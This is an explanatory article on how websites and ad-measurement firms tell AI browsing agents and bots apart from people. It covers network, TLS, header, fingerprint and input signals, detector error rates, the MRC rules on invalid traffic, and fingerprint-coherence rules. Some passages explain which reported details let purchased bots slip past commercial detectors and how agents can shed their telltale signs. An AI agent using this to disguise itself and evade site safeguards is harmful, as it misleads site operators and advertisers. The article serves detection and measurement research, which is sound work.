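# Telling AI agents apart from people in web traffic

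## What a website can observe about a visitor

Bot detection means deciding whether a person or a program is visiting a website. Site operators do it to keep out scrapers, ticket scalpers and people trying stolen passwords. Advertising auditors do it because advertisers pay to reach people, and measurement rules exclude "invalid traffic", much of it automated. Bots account for 30 to 50 per cent of web traffic, according to industry figures in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), by Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues.

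Detectors have long identified programs by their mistakes, such as a browser that reports impossible details about itself or a pointer that moves in ways a person's wouldn't. AI browsing agents make fewer of these mistakes. An AI browsing agent (or agent) is software in which a language model decides what to do on a website and acts through a browser, usually the same kind that people use. The site's operator sees only the connection, the requests, and whatever the site's code can read inside the visitor's browser, and has to infer the rest.

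### One visit, layer by layer

When a visitor opens an airline's booking page, the server first receives a network (IP) address. Each address belongs to a block that an organisation runs, such as a home broadband provider, a university or a data centre. Commercial services label addresses by type of owner and record of abuse. An address describes the connection, but a site can learn little from it about the program using that connection. The phones and laptops in one household, for example, usually share an address.

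Next the browser sets up an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. Its first message, the Client Hello, is normally unencrypted and lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and optional extensions the browser supports. The contents and their order depend on the software library that built the message (Firefox uses one, Chrome and its relatives another), so a site can condense the list into a short code and compare it with the codes of known software. The common scheme for this is JA4. A match doesn't uniquely identify a browser, because many programs can share one code, and a single browser can produce several, for instance when it resumes an earlier session.

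The visitor's software then sends a request for the page with HTTP headers, which are short lines of text about the browser and the request. The User-Agent header names the browser and operating system. (The term predates AI agents and is unrelated to them.) Other headers give the visitor's preferred languages, the page the visitor came from, and cookies from earlier visits. Headers whose names begin with Sec-Fetch give the reason for the request, including whether the browser wants a whole page or just an image, and whether a user's action triggered the request. A program can set most headers to any value, so they are useful evidence mainly when they disagree with each other or with another layer.

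Once the page loads, the site can run JavaScript in the visitor's browser to read the screen size, time zone, fonts, number of processor cores, permission settings and many other details. Together these details form the browser fingerprint. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with human volunteers and turned the fingerprint into 418 features for its classifier.

The last layer is input. The browser notifies the page's code whenever a key goes down or comes up, the pointer moves, the page scrolls or a form field changes, and the code can record the time of each event. From those times, a script can calculate how long each key stayed down and how long the visitor waited before pressing the next one. The logger that Kang, Jeong and colleagues built for *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) records the pointer's position at most once every 16 milliseconds, roughly once per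 screen refresh. It sends its records only when the visitor leaves the page, the tab goes out of view or 5,000 events have accumulated, because constant reports would mix with the visitor's own requests and distort their recorded timing.

Browsers also mark each event as trusted or untrusted, which lets a page distinguish a real click from one generated by a script on the page. This does little to detect agents, because browser-automation software also produces trusted events (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, 2026).

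A server receives the visitor's IP address and Client Hello before it sends any of the page, so it can refuse the visit at that point. Typing and pointer evidence takes seconds or minutes to build up, and by then the visitor has read the page and may have submitted a form.

### Crawlers, scripted browsers and agents

The simplest automated visitors are crawlers and scrapers built on plain HTTP software, such as the command-line tool cURL. They fetch a page's code without running it, so they leave an address, a Client Hello and some headers, but nothing in the JavaScript or input layers. Many AI products visit sites this way. Fayolle and colleagues excluded the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants from their tests of agents because these typically retrieved pages with simple requests and took no actions on them.

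Some of these visitors identify themselves. OpenAI publishes the User-Agent text and IP addresses for GPTBot, which gathers training data; OAI-SearchBot, which serves its search features; and ChatGPT-User, which may fetch a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. OpenAI warns that robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request.

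In a scripted browser, a program uses a framework such as Selenium, Puppeteer or Playwright to control a real browser, so the page's JavaScript runs and the site can collect data at every layer. The program follows instructions written in advance and tends to fail when the site presents something those instructions don't cover.

AI agents often use the same automation frameworks as conventional scripts, so the network traffic and browser fingerprint of an agent built on Playwright can look much like those of an ordinary Playwright script. Unlike a script, an agent uses a language model to pick each action after seeing the page, so an unexpected pop-up need not stop it. A site that wants to allow only one of the two therefore has to look at what the visitor does.

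Agents can also identify themselves. Google publishes a User-Agent text and IP addresses for Google-Agent, which covers agents on Google's servers that browse and act at a user's request. Product names are a poor guide to whether a visitor will act on a website or only read it. According to Manic (2026), in *Chrome Auto-Browse Acts On Your Website, Apple's Siri AI Only Reads It*, Chrome's auto-browse feature acts on a website, while Apple's Siri AI only reads it.

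### How an agent works through a page

An agent runs in a loop. It observes the page, the model chooses an action, and the harness (the software around the model) carries it out. The agent then observes the changed page and repeats the process. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), the loop ends when the task is complete, the agent can make no progress, or the agent decides to stop.

The model acts on the page only through the harness. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the harness numbers every element on the page, the model replies with a command to click, say, element 1582, and the harness clicks that element. Whether any pointer movement precedes the click depends on how the harness is written.

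Agents observe pages in two main ways. Some read the page's code, either as the full tree of elements that the browser keeps in memory (the DOM) or as the accessibility tree, a slimmer version with roles and labels that browsers maintain for screen readers. Others use screenshots and reply with coordinates. Many combine the two. The method can affect the behavior a website sees. Kang and colleagues explain that an agent that reads code may find a button far below the visible part of the page and go straight to it, whereas one that works from screenshots has to scroll down and take another screenshot.

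Harnesses also differ in how much they do per decision. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a design that can fill dozens of form fields in one bulk action, where a person would fill them one at a time. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how well agents handle individual page controls, the open-source harness Browser Use can take up to four actions per model reply, while the other three set-ups take exactly one. The benchmark runs the same tasks under all four to separate the effect of a stronger model from that of better tools. Anyone reading traffic logs needs to make the same distinction, because the same model can produce quite different patterns of activity in different harnesses.

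What a site can observe depends heavily on where the agent's browser runs. A cloud agent runs on its provider's servers, so the site sees details of those machines and usually their IP addresses, though some providers route visits through home connections. A local agent runs in a browser on the user's own machine, so the site sees the user's IP address and details of the user's screen, fonts and processor. If the agent works in the user's everyday browser, it may also use that browser's cookies and logins. Some local agents open a fresh browser with no history, which gives the site a little more evidence that the visitor is an agent.

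The products move quickly between these arrangements. In October 2026, Rijo reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026) that ChatGPT's Work mode could act in tabs the user already had open in Chrome. In July, OpenAI had set 9 August as the closing date for Atlas, its AI browser, and planned to move the functions into another app, according to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026). Atlas is one of the seven agents in the study by Wang and colleagues, so part of the evidence from that spring describes a product that OpenAI has since decided to close.

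### Where mistakes come from

In this field, a mistake is a trace that a person on an ordinary device would be unlikely to leave. An agent that books the right flight can still make many mistakes in this sense.

Some signs of an agent come from the machine and browser. ChatGPT Agent, a cloud agent from OpenAI, reported 13 processor cores throughout the tests by Wang and colleagues, which few home computers have. Other signs come from the harness. Skyvern, an open-source agent, leaves about 10 milliseconds between keystrokes because its code sets that gap. Others come from the model's decisions about which links to follow, what to write and what to leave out. Four of the six agents that Kang and colleagues studied skipped the last page of their assignment in all 30 trials, which the researchers attributed to those agents planning the whole route in advance.

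Some signals can come from both the model and the harness. For example, a long pause before a click may reflect the time the model takes to answer, but it also depends on how often the harness consults the model.

A better AI model directly improves only an agent's decisions. It does not change other things a website can observe, such as the number of cores on a rented server or the gap between two simulated keystrokes. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Fayolle and colleagues found that swapping the model inside an agent had no significant effect on its TLS codes. Choudhary and colleagues trace the signal in their detector to the automation software, with no sign that it reflects the model's reasoning.

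This helps detectors less than it may seem to, because others can remove the telltale signs that the model leaves. A developer can change the harness in the next release, and moving the agent onto the user's computer replaces an unusual machine with an ordinary one. Sometimes the agent can remove a sign itself, if its harness allows it. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, normally fills a text field all at once, but it switched to keystrokes when Wang and colleagues told their agents to type that way. No other agent in the study changed its method in response.

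It is useful to ask of any signal what produces it, what would remove it, and whether it remains when the agent runs in its user's own browser. A data-centre address comes from the provider's servers, so it disappears if the traffic takes a different route to the site or the agent runs at home. If a form field's contents change without a key press, the harness produced the change. That signal remains when the agent runs on the user's computer, because the harness runs there too, and it lasts until the harness is rewritten to remove it. It looks much more durable than the address, but many people use password managers, which also fill in fields without keystrokes.

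### Scoring a detector

That last problem concerns error rates. In an invented example, a detector judges 1,000 visits, 100 from agents and 900 from people.

| | Flagged as agent | Passed as person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of agents that the detector catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people it wrongly flags, 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged visits that were agents, 90 out of 135, or about 67 per cent.

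The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. It is twice the number of agents caught, divided by that figure plus the number of errors of both kinds. Here that is 180 / (180 + 45 + 10), or about 0.77.

Precision and F1 depend on how common agents are. If the same detector, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, is applied to 10,000 visits of which 100 are by agents, it still catches 90 agents but now flags 495 people. Precision falls to 15 per cent and F1 to 0.26. Researchers often test on samples with roughly equal numbers of agents and people, a mix that is rare in real traffic.

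High sensitivity alone doesn't show that a detector works, since it can reach 100 per cent by flagging every visitor. Choudhary and colleagues found that one of their single-feature detectors labelled every visit an agent. It caught every agent, but its precision was 0.33 because agents made up a third of the sample. Its F1 for agents works out at 0.5. Its F1 was zero for both people and conventional bots, and the average across the three groups, known as macro-F1, was 0.17.

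All these measures require knowing who each visitor really was. Researchers learn this by building a website for the purpose, called a honey site. Wang and colleagues gave every agent trial and every volunteer a page at its own random address and answered all other requests with an error, to keep stray crawlers out of the data.

In a closed-set test of a detector, every visitor belongs to a kind that the detector saw in training. An open-set test adds kinds it has never seen, which is closer to what happens on a working website, where new agents and new versions of old ones keep arriving. Wang and colleagues ran a closed-set test. So did Kang and colleagues, who say that they did not test their classifier on any agent version left out of its training.

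The difference matters because a standard classifier has to give an unfamiliar visitor one of the labels it knows, and "person" may be the nearest. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors only on people and conventional bots, then tested them on agents. One detector caught every agent, and the other three labelled between 30 and 39 per cent of them as people. The researchers attribute the errors to the lack of a separate label for agents, but concede in a footnote that a two-label detector would catch agents if its training data had included them as bots. Much of the failure therefore comes from the absence of agents in the training data.

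## Deciding which automated visits count as invalid

Advertisers usually pay by the impression, meaning one display of an ad, or by the click, and an automated visitor can generate both. When an agent opens a news article in an ordinary browser, the ads load and the impression count rises as it would for a person. Suppose an advertiser pays $10 per thousand impressions and a campaign records a million of them, 80,000 from agents. The advertiser owes $10,000 if the agents' impressions count as valid and $9,200 if they don't, in which case the publisher loses $800.

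Publishers don't get credit for an ad just because it loaded. DoubleVerify, a company that checks ad traffic for advertisers, says in a reply to critics, *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report*, that its billable counts include only valid impressions. Bot clicks are a further problem, because advertisers use clicks to judge which ads and sites work. DoubleVerify's *Swat That Bot* (2025) reports tests in which AI bots made up to 15 per cent of the clicks on unprotected ads, though the company sells the protection.

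The buyer and seller of an ad may use different measurement firms, and they will disagree about the bill unless those firms exclude the same visits. In the United States, the common rules come from the Media Rating Council (MRC), a non-profit that sets minimum standards for media measurement and uses independent audits to decide who meets them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Media Rating Council*). Its current rules on invalid traffic date from June 2020, before people had AI agents to browse for them.

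### The 2020 standard

The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines invalid traffic as activity that fails certain quality or completeness criteria, or that otherwise isn't legitimate traffic that should be counted. The MRC says traffic might fall short because it is non-human or because someone designed it to inflate the figures. The definition is rather circular, since it comes close to calling traffic invalid when it isn't legitimate. Most of the practical guidance is in the examples, which the MRC divides into two categories.

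General invalid traffic, or GIVT, is traffic that a firm can find by routine means, such as looking up an address on a list. It includes traffic from known crawlers, from data centres that consistently send invalid traffic, and from software whose User-Agent header doesn't belong to a known browser. Sessions in software that can't display images also count, and the MRC mentions headless browsers, which run without a visible window, in this category. Pages that a browser loads in advance in case its user wants them count too, unless the user then views the ads.

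Sophisticated invalid traffic, or SIVT, takes advanced analysis, several corroborating signals or substantial human work to identify. Examples include custom automation tools running on dedicated machines, malware browsing from hijacked home computers, crawlers disguised as human visitors, falsified clicks, and ads hidden behind other content. Much of this is fraud, but the definition depends on how hard the traffic is to identify, so a program with no fraudulent purpose could be SIVT if it looked enough like a person.

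Every accredited firm must detect GIVT and remove it from the counts that determine payment. Detecting SIVT is optional for many firms, though the MRC strongly encourages it and requires it for figures that break an audience down by demographics or behaviour. Firms may remove SIVT some time after the visit and report it only as a total for the campaign, so that the people behind it can't work out how it was detected.

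The MRC expects some traffic to move from SIVT to GIVT as the industry develops shared lists and standard checks for difficult cases. A firm that finds a bad data-centre source through advanced analysis may classify it as SIVT, but should periodically report such sources so that other firms can filter them by list. An AI agent's traffic could also move to GIVT, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same, once its provider publishes the addresses it uses. Google does this for Google-Agent, so any firm can identify that agent with a lookup.

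The MRC requires firms to filter invalid traffic from the three largest hosting companies, which it names as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It makes an exception, important for cloud agents, for visits that only pass through a data centre on their way from a legitimate user and for legitimate browsing from virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a larger one. Some employers give their staff desktops of this kind, so a person reading the news at work can appear to be browsing from a data centre.

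The MRC doesn't define "legitimate" in this exception or require that a person do the browsing. It was presumably thinking of people like that office worker. But a cloud agent shopping for its user often browses from a virtual machine too, and people disagree about whether its browsing is legitimate.

Human visits can also be invalid. The MRC classes click farms, where organisers direct many people to click on ads, as SIVT, and it excludes clicks that a page tricks people into making. Reward programmes, which openly give people something for their activity, are valid provided their purpose isn't to manipulate the figures, although the MRC suggests reporting them separately. Bots are invalid even when they are harmless or welcome. Crawlers that a publisher has allowed in, for example to check that its pages are suitable for advertisers, are still GIVT, and the MRC encourages firms to list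 them separately from the rest.

So having a person behind a visit isn't enough to make it valid. The examples don't show whether a valid visit must have a person behind it, because in 2020 almost nobody could send software to do their shopping.

### How measurement firms classify agents

In the meantime, measurement firms have fitted agents into the existing categories. *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026) explains how this works at HUMAN Security, which detects ad fraud and other automated abuse. HUMAN flags declared automation, including that of every major agent provider, as GIVT, and undeclared or deceptive automation as SIVT. Each week it sees tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests (a bid request invites advertisers to compete for an ad slot) and filters all of them as GIVT. That figure leaves out any agents that went unrecognised.

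In autumn 2025, DoubleVerify and its competitor Integral Ad Science (IAS) both counted agents within GIVT and did not report them separately, according to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*. IAS told Digiday that it reported declared AI agents, chatbots and scrapers as GIVT but did not regard them as fraud. That November, DoubleVerify (2025) announced a product to measure agents specifically. The company listed sessions by Atlas and by Comet Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's browser, among "general and sophisticated invalid traffic types". By December, DoubleVerify, like HUMAN, classed declared AI activity as GIVT and evasive activity as SIVT.

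HUMAN's rule is close to the MRC's but not identical. An agent that never identifies itself might run in a headless browser that a standard check can catch. Judged by how hard it is to detect, such an agent is GIVT, but HUMAN's rule classes it as SIVT. Total invalid traffic is the same either way, but many advertisers read the SIVT column as fraud.

Integral Ad Science (IAS) describes SIVT as malicious and designed to avoid detection. That description is hard to apply to URLScan, a service that scans websites. URLScan's chief executive told DoubleVerify that the scanner looks like an ordinary browser because identifying itself would defeat the purpose. The scanner is therefore undeclared, but it is hardly an ad fraud scheme. IAS says it has put URLScan's impressions in three categories: GIVT, SIVT and "reduced value inventory", its own label for traffic that works against an advertiser's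 interests.

IAS was responding to a March 2025 report by Adalytics, a firm that investigates online advertising. Adalytics found that an IAS tool for publishers had labelled 17 per cent of page views by declared data-centre bots as valid human traffic, and 77 per cent of those by undeclared bots. IAS disputes the findings and says that outsiders can't accurately read its systems' decisions. The two sides agree that the declared bots should not have counted, but still disagree about whether the filters caught them.

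### An alarm at Salon

A rise in invalid traffic can cost a publisher more than the price of the excluded ads. Justin Wohl, Salon's former chief revenue officer and still a contractor for the news site, told Digiday that a "mid-sized" advertiser stopped all its spending there in autumn 2025 after IAS warned of invalid traffic. He blamed a spike in agent visits and complained that the buyer could have declined to pay for those ads and kept the rest, since plenty of Salon's readers were human.

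Neither the buyer nor IAS gave its account of the episode in the article. Digiday also includes crawlers that fetch a page so that a chatbot can answer a question among its "agentic visitors". Many of the visits to Salon may have come from such crawlers, and would have counted as GIVT long before AI browsers existed. DoubleVerify had already recorded an 86 per cent year-on-year rise in GIVT for the second half of 2024, mainly from AI crawlers and scrapers.

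Other publishers may have less to fear. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an ad management company, told Digiday that his firm had looked hard for such traffic and not found enough to worry about. Azad and Waters similarly say that agents are not yet a main source of abuse. Still, if Wohl is right about Salon, a buyer judged the whole site by its high GIVT figure, even though GIVT is supposed to be harmless traffic that firms filter out and nobody pays for.

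### Rules in preparation

The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (8 July 2026) acknowledges the gap and includes a list of "grey-areas" in invalid traffic. One is how to recognise ad exposure from agents with a human involved, which the MRC calls "agentic validity". Another, close to Salon's complaint, is that scraping by AI companies can worsen an entire site's invalid-traffic classification, which the MRC describes as collateral damage to publishers.

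The paper doesn't say how much human involvement would be enough, and its definitions don't help much. It describes agentic AI as acting "without human intervention", but includes in that category assistive AI, which helps people with their own tasks, and embedded AI, which companies build into existing products such as browsers. An assistant that fills in a form while its user watches could fit all three definitions. The MRC notes that its categories can overlap, but a rule about human involvement will need more precise definitions.

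In July the MRC expected to complete its new AI standards in phases through 2026 and early 2027, but the timetable has since slipped. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a post of 10 November scheduled the first draft for public comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second phase by the middle of that year. The planned topics include "invalid traffic and validity". The new rules will supplement the existing ones, so auditors will keep applying the 2020 standard to agents for some time.

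The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, published draft guidance on bots on 27 May 2026 and took comments until late June. The guidance is about which visitors a publisher should let in, not which visits count as invalid. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Tech Lab wrote it because many publishers had no formal strategy for non-human traffic, and that it sets out the trade-offs and running costs of each approach. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Guidance for Managing AI Crawlers and Bots* (2026) describes it as a companion to a technical framework for managing how crawlers use content. The Tech Lab's Hillary Slattery told AdExchanger that blocking every crawler is a poor option because it also shuts out useful ones, such as those that check which companies may sell a site's ad space.

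Restricting agents' access can still reduce the measurement problem, because an agent that never reaches an ad-funded page creates no ad impression to classify. According to PPC Land, IAB Australia has built on the draft with a framework that advises publishers to admit live AI agents conditionally and restrict them on ad-funded pages. The framework advises brands to let agents into their product pages. These restrictions only work on agents that the publisher can recognise.

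### Five visits under the current rules

The following five cases show how much the 2020 standard covers. The verdicts are interpretations of its text, since the MRC has not ruled on the cases that involve agents.

| Visit | Who chooses the actions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Signed cloud agent | A model | Probably GIVT |
| Unsigned cloud agent on a home network address | A model | SIVT, if a firm detects it |
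| Assistant in its user's browser, with the user watching | A model, under supervision | Unsettled |
| Purchased bot traffic | A script or a model | Invalid, in either category |
| Click farm | People | SIVT |

The signed cloud agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, so a site can confirm who sent them. That makes detection routine, so if the visit is invalid, it belongs in GIVT. The case for calling it invalid is strong, because a program chooses the actions, the traffic comes from a data centre, and the browser may well be headless. HUMAN and DoubleVerify would both classify it as GIVT. The main argument for calling it valid is the exception for legitimate browsing from virtual machines. The signature doesn't strengthen that argument, because it identifies the sender but doesn't show whether a person will see the ads.

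The unsigned cloud agent reaches the site through a household connection and doesn't identify itself. It fits the SIVT example of automation tools on a dedicated machine, which doesn't mention motive. Two other examples fit less well. The MRC excludes proxies that exist to manipulate counts or pass on invalid traffic, but applying this to the agent assumes that its visit is invalid. The MRC also excludes bots that masquerade as legitimate users, and it's debatable whether an agent masquerades just by using Chrome without identifying itself. A firm can exclude the visit under the automation-tools example without settling either question. However, a firm that checks only for GIVT probably won't detect the agent.

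In the third case, a woman asks the assistant in her own browser to compare running shoes and watches as it scrolls past two ads on a review site, so a person saw the ads even though software loaded the page. The nearest SIVT example, automation on devices that people also use, covers infected and hijacked machines and automated activity that someone has an incentive to run. Neither applies here. The MRC tells firms to separate valid from invalid activity on a single device, but it wrote that instruction for compromised machines.

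The rule on preloaded pages is a better guide. In that case too, software in a real person's browser fetches a page without being asked, and the ads count only if the person goes on to view them. By analogy, the two impressions would be valid. A click that the assistant chose to make would be much harder to defend, so the same visit might be valid for counting impressions but invalid for counting clicks. The MRC has not extended the rule in this way. Even if it did, a measurement firm would struggle to apply it, because a page's code can detect when its tab is hidden but not whether the user has left the room.

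A publisher short of readers might buy 50,000 visits from a supplier, which then sends bots. The visits are invalid because someone produced them to inflate the count. They are GIVT if a list of known data centres identifies them, and SIVT if the supplier used hijacked home computers and finding them took deeper analysis. Visits from AI agents might be harder to detect than those from the supplier's scripts, but they would still be invalid. The MRC lets measurement firms buy suspect traffic for research, as long as they remove all of it from billable counts and reported figures.

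Workers in a click farm tap on ads across hundreds of phones. A detector that looked only for signs of automation would accept all their visits. The visits count as sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) because somebody organised them, and a firm has to show this by finding patterns across many users or devices.

The standard is clearest about deliberate attempts to inflate traffic numbers and least clear about the woman with the running shoes, who only wanted help and has no stake in the review site's ad revenue.

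### Whether an agent's visit should count

The main argument against counting agents is that advertisers buy display ads to make an impression on people. Barrett Media's *If AI Is Part of the Audience, How Should It Be Counted?* quotes the media writer Nick Cicero's summary of the present system, that if a human didn't see something, it doesn't count. An agent that works from a page's code may never process the ad's image, and its user may not be looking at the screen.

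Agents also click a lot. In a DoubleVerify test, Comet made dozens of clicks and searches after a researcher asked it to find and buy pistachio-scented body lotion. Gilit Saporta, who heads DoubleVerify's fraud lab, said in MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* that agents may click on the wrong part of a page. An advertiser who pays by the click would pay for those errors.

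DoubleVerify has nevertheless become a leading advocate for treating some agents as a legitimate audience. Its chief executive, Mark Zagorski, argues in AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that agents acting for real consumers have a strong intention to buy, and that "invalid traffic" no longer describes them properly. The argument has some merit, because a person who sends an agent to shop for body lotion is a much better prospect than a reader who scrolls past a lotion ad. MediaPost reported that under DoubleVerify's new service, an ad that no human sees might still count as a valid impression if a valid agent identified it.

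Zagorski's company sells agent measurement, and its other statements are more cautious. *Swat That Bot* says only that clicks by AI browsers "may have business value", and that scrapers' constant clicking generally doesn't lead to sales. DoubleVerify's 2026 report, as PPC Land describes it, still treats harmless bots' activity as GIVT that advertisers should remove from their results.

The user's intent to buy also isn't evidence that the ad did anything, since she wanted lotion before any ad loaded. It shows only that she is a valuable customer. An advertiser would need evidence that the ad changed which lotion the agent chose, and DoubleVerify's account of the Comet test includes none. Without such evidence, the case for charging advertisers the ordinary rate for an unseen ad is weak.

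Excluding agents altogether means that an ad gets no credit when it steers an agent towards a brand and the agent buys, even though the retailer has made a real sale. This is because the Media Rating Council forbids firms to credit a sale to any invalid impression or click. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the industry's main trade body, has been working on a framework for crediting AI's part in sales, due on 12 November 2026. Digiday's *The IAB is developing a framework to tackle AI advertising measurement* reports that Caroline Giegerich, who was drafting the framework, said some of the necessary evidence doesn't exist. She answered "everything" when asked what the participants had found hardest to agree on.

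Separate totals would deal with much of the disagreement. Zagorski asks for new or separate definitions, and the MRC already encourages a separate line for bots that publishers have let in. An advertiser could then compare this year's human audience with last year's and decide what, if anything, an agent's visit is worth. But firms can count agents separately only if they recognise them. Google concedes in its description of its ad filters that nobody can always know a visitor's identity or intent, and that some invalid traffic will probably get through. An unsigned agent on a home connection could easily be among that traffic, and would then be counted as a person.

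## Checking whether a browser's reported details fit together

An agent that doesn't identify itself still uses a browser, which reports a screen size, a processor, a time zone and dozens of other details. A coherence check tests whether they could all be true of one real device at the same moment. Details that are ordinary on their own can still contradict each other. For example, many people browse on computers without touchscreens, but every iPhone has a touchscreen, so if a browser reports an iPhone without touch input, at least one of those details is false.

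To build this check, developers use a script to collect the details from each visitor. They look for pairs of values that no real device combines and write each pair as a rule that software can apply to new visits. Then they test the rules on people's visits, because a combination that looks impossible may come from an unusual phone or a privacy tool.

The check works because browsers reveal the same fact in several places. The operating system, for instance, appears in the User-Agent header, in JavaScript's platform value, and indirectly in the name of the graphics chip. A program that changes one of these but not the others leaves a contradiction.

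### From privacy tools to bots

The early research was about people avoiding advertising trackers. Some installed browser extensions that changed the User-Agent, and Nikiforakis and colleagues argued that the resulting contradictions made their browsers easier to pick out. *FP-Scanner* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to a wider range of privacy tools.

FP-Scanner looked for conflicts involving the operating system, the browser, the device and the canvas, an area where a page can draw images. One test compared the User-Agent in the header with the copy available to JavaScript, since simple tools changed only the header. Another compared the operating system with the graphics chip. If the chip's name included "VMware", the browser was running in a virtual machine. None of the tools falsified details consistently enough to escape detection, and FP-Scanner could also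 recover some of the true values, such as the real operating system.

Commercial trackers were already running similar checks. Vastel and colleagues found that a script from Augur tested for touch support on devices that claimed to be mobile, but they couldn't tell whether it was meant to catch bots or track people.

They also described Blink, a privacy tool that avoided the problem by running the browser in a virtual machine and changing that machine's fonts, plugins and browsers between sessions. The reported details didn't conflict because they were true of the virtual machine.

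Later work applied the method to bots. In his thesis, Vastel (2019) tested fingerprint-based detection against crawlers with altered fingerprints. *Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to check whether visitors' details matched the browsers they claimed to be using, to catch criminals taking over accounts. It relied on a financial company's labels of which visits were fraudulent, and such labels can omit bots the company didn't notice.

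### Half a million purchased visits

Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) got around this in *FP-Inconsistent* by buying bot traffic. They paid 20 sellers on SEOClerks, an online marketplace where sellers advertise "real" and "organic" visitors, to send traffic to a honey site. Each seller received a web address containing its own random string, so the researchers could tell which seller sent each request. The site recorded only requests that included one of these strings, and it recorded 507,080 of them between September and November 2023. The researchers assumed that all the visitors were programs. Contradictions in the data make this likely for a large share of them.

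The honey site also ran two commercial bot detectors, DataDome and BotD. DataDome missed 44.56 per cent of the requests and BotD missed 52.93 per cent, although the companies advertised accuracy of 99 and 99.5 per cent. (The paper's abstract swaps the two miss rates.) Results varied widely between sellers, with three getting every request past BotD and another getting almost none past it.

Some reported details helped bots evade detection. A bot whose browser reported a PDF-viewer plugin was almost certain to get past BotD. Among the three sellers whose bots got past DataDome most often, 84.7 per cent of requests reported fewer than eight processor cores, compared with 38.16 per cent among the three whose bots got past it least often.

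A seller could achieve this by using machines that really have few cores or by changing what the browser reports. To find out which, Venugopalan and colleagues looked at visits labelled as coming from iPhones. iPhones come in only 12 screen resolutions, but these visits reported 83. Of the ten resolutions most likely to get past DataDome, nine don't exist on any iPhone.

Some browsers' time zones didn't match their network addresses either. One seller promised visitors from Europe, and 99.83 per cent of its requests came from network addresses in time zones used in Europe, but only 56 per cent of the browsers had their clocks set to one of those zones.

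Other conflicts appeared only when the researchers compared requests over time. The site stored a large random number in a cookie on each visitor's first request, so later requests with the same number should have come from the same device. The platform value describes the type of processor and shouldn't change on a given device, but requests with the most common cookie reported many platforms.

### Turning odd combinations into rules

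The script recorded more than 30 details, too many to examine every combination of values. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore sorted the details into four groups (screen, device, browser and location) and compared pairs within each group.

The researchers counted how many different values appeared alongside each value. A real iPhone always reports that its screen can register five touches at once, so "iPhone" should appear with only one touch count, but in the purchased traffic it appeared with several. The researchers started with the values that appeared with the most others, used their knowledge of what real devices can do to decide which combinations were impossible, and wrote those as rules.

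| Group | Example of a pair that breaks a rule |
|---|---|
| Screen | An iPhone with no touch support |
| Device | A Mac with 48 processor cores |
| Browser | Safari running on Windows |
| Location | A network address in California and a clock set to Shanghai time |

A mismatch between a browser's time zone and the location of its connection is weaker evidence than the other mismatches. A person can easily cause one by using a VPN in another country, or by arriving in California with a laptop still set to Shanghai time.

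Rules for conflicts over time compare each new request with earlier ones. If every earlier request with a certain cookie reported four processor cores and a new one reports six, the new request breaks a rule. A request also breaks a rule if its time zone differs from those already seen from its network address. The earlier requests still pass, because nothing contradicted them when they arrived.

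Venugopalan and colleagues applied the rules to requests that the commercial detectors had missed. The table gives the share of all purchased requests detected.

| | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| With rules for conflicts within a request | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| With rules for conflicts over time | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| With both sets of rules | 76.88% | 70.86% |

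With both sets of rules, the share of bot traffic that DataDome missed fell from 44.56 to 23.12 per cent, a relative cut of 48.11 per cent. For BotD the cut was 44.95 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from the rules for conflicts within a single request. The rules for conflicts over time added only about one percentage point by themselves, and a bot can avoid those that depend on cookies by deleting its cookies.

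To test the rules on new requests, the researchers derived them from 80 per cent of the data and applied them to the rest. The detection rate fell by less than half a percentage point. This is encouraging, but the test requests came from the same 20 sellers during the same three months, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would detect a new seller's bots. The results for individual sellers suggest that this could vary a lot. For one seller, the rules raised DataDome's detection rate from 16.26 to 66.27 per cent. For another, which sent only 382 requests, the rate rose from 2.88 to 7.59 per cent.

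Venugopalan and colleagues published their rules and hope detection companies will adopt them as filter lists, much as ad blockers share lists of trackers. Catching bots with such a list would be fairly routine, so some of their traffic could move from SIVT to GIVT under the Media Rating Council's standard.

### False alarms

To test the rules on people, Venugopalan and colleagues gave students at their university a separate web address, which received 2,206 requests. The rules wrongly flagged 3.16 per cent of these requests, or about 70. The researchers think the students responsible were probably experimenting with extensions that change the User-Agent. The figures count requests rather than people, so a few students who kept reloading the page could account for most of the 70. The rate among the general public might be higher or lower, but even 3.16 per cent is a high error rate for a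 site where most visitors are people.

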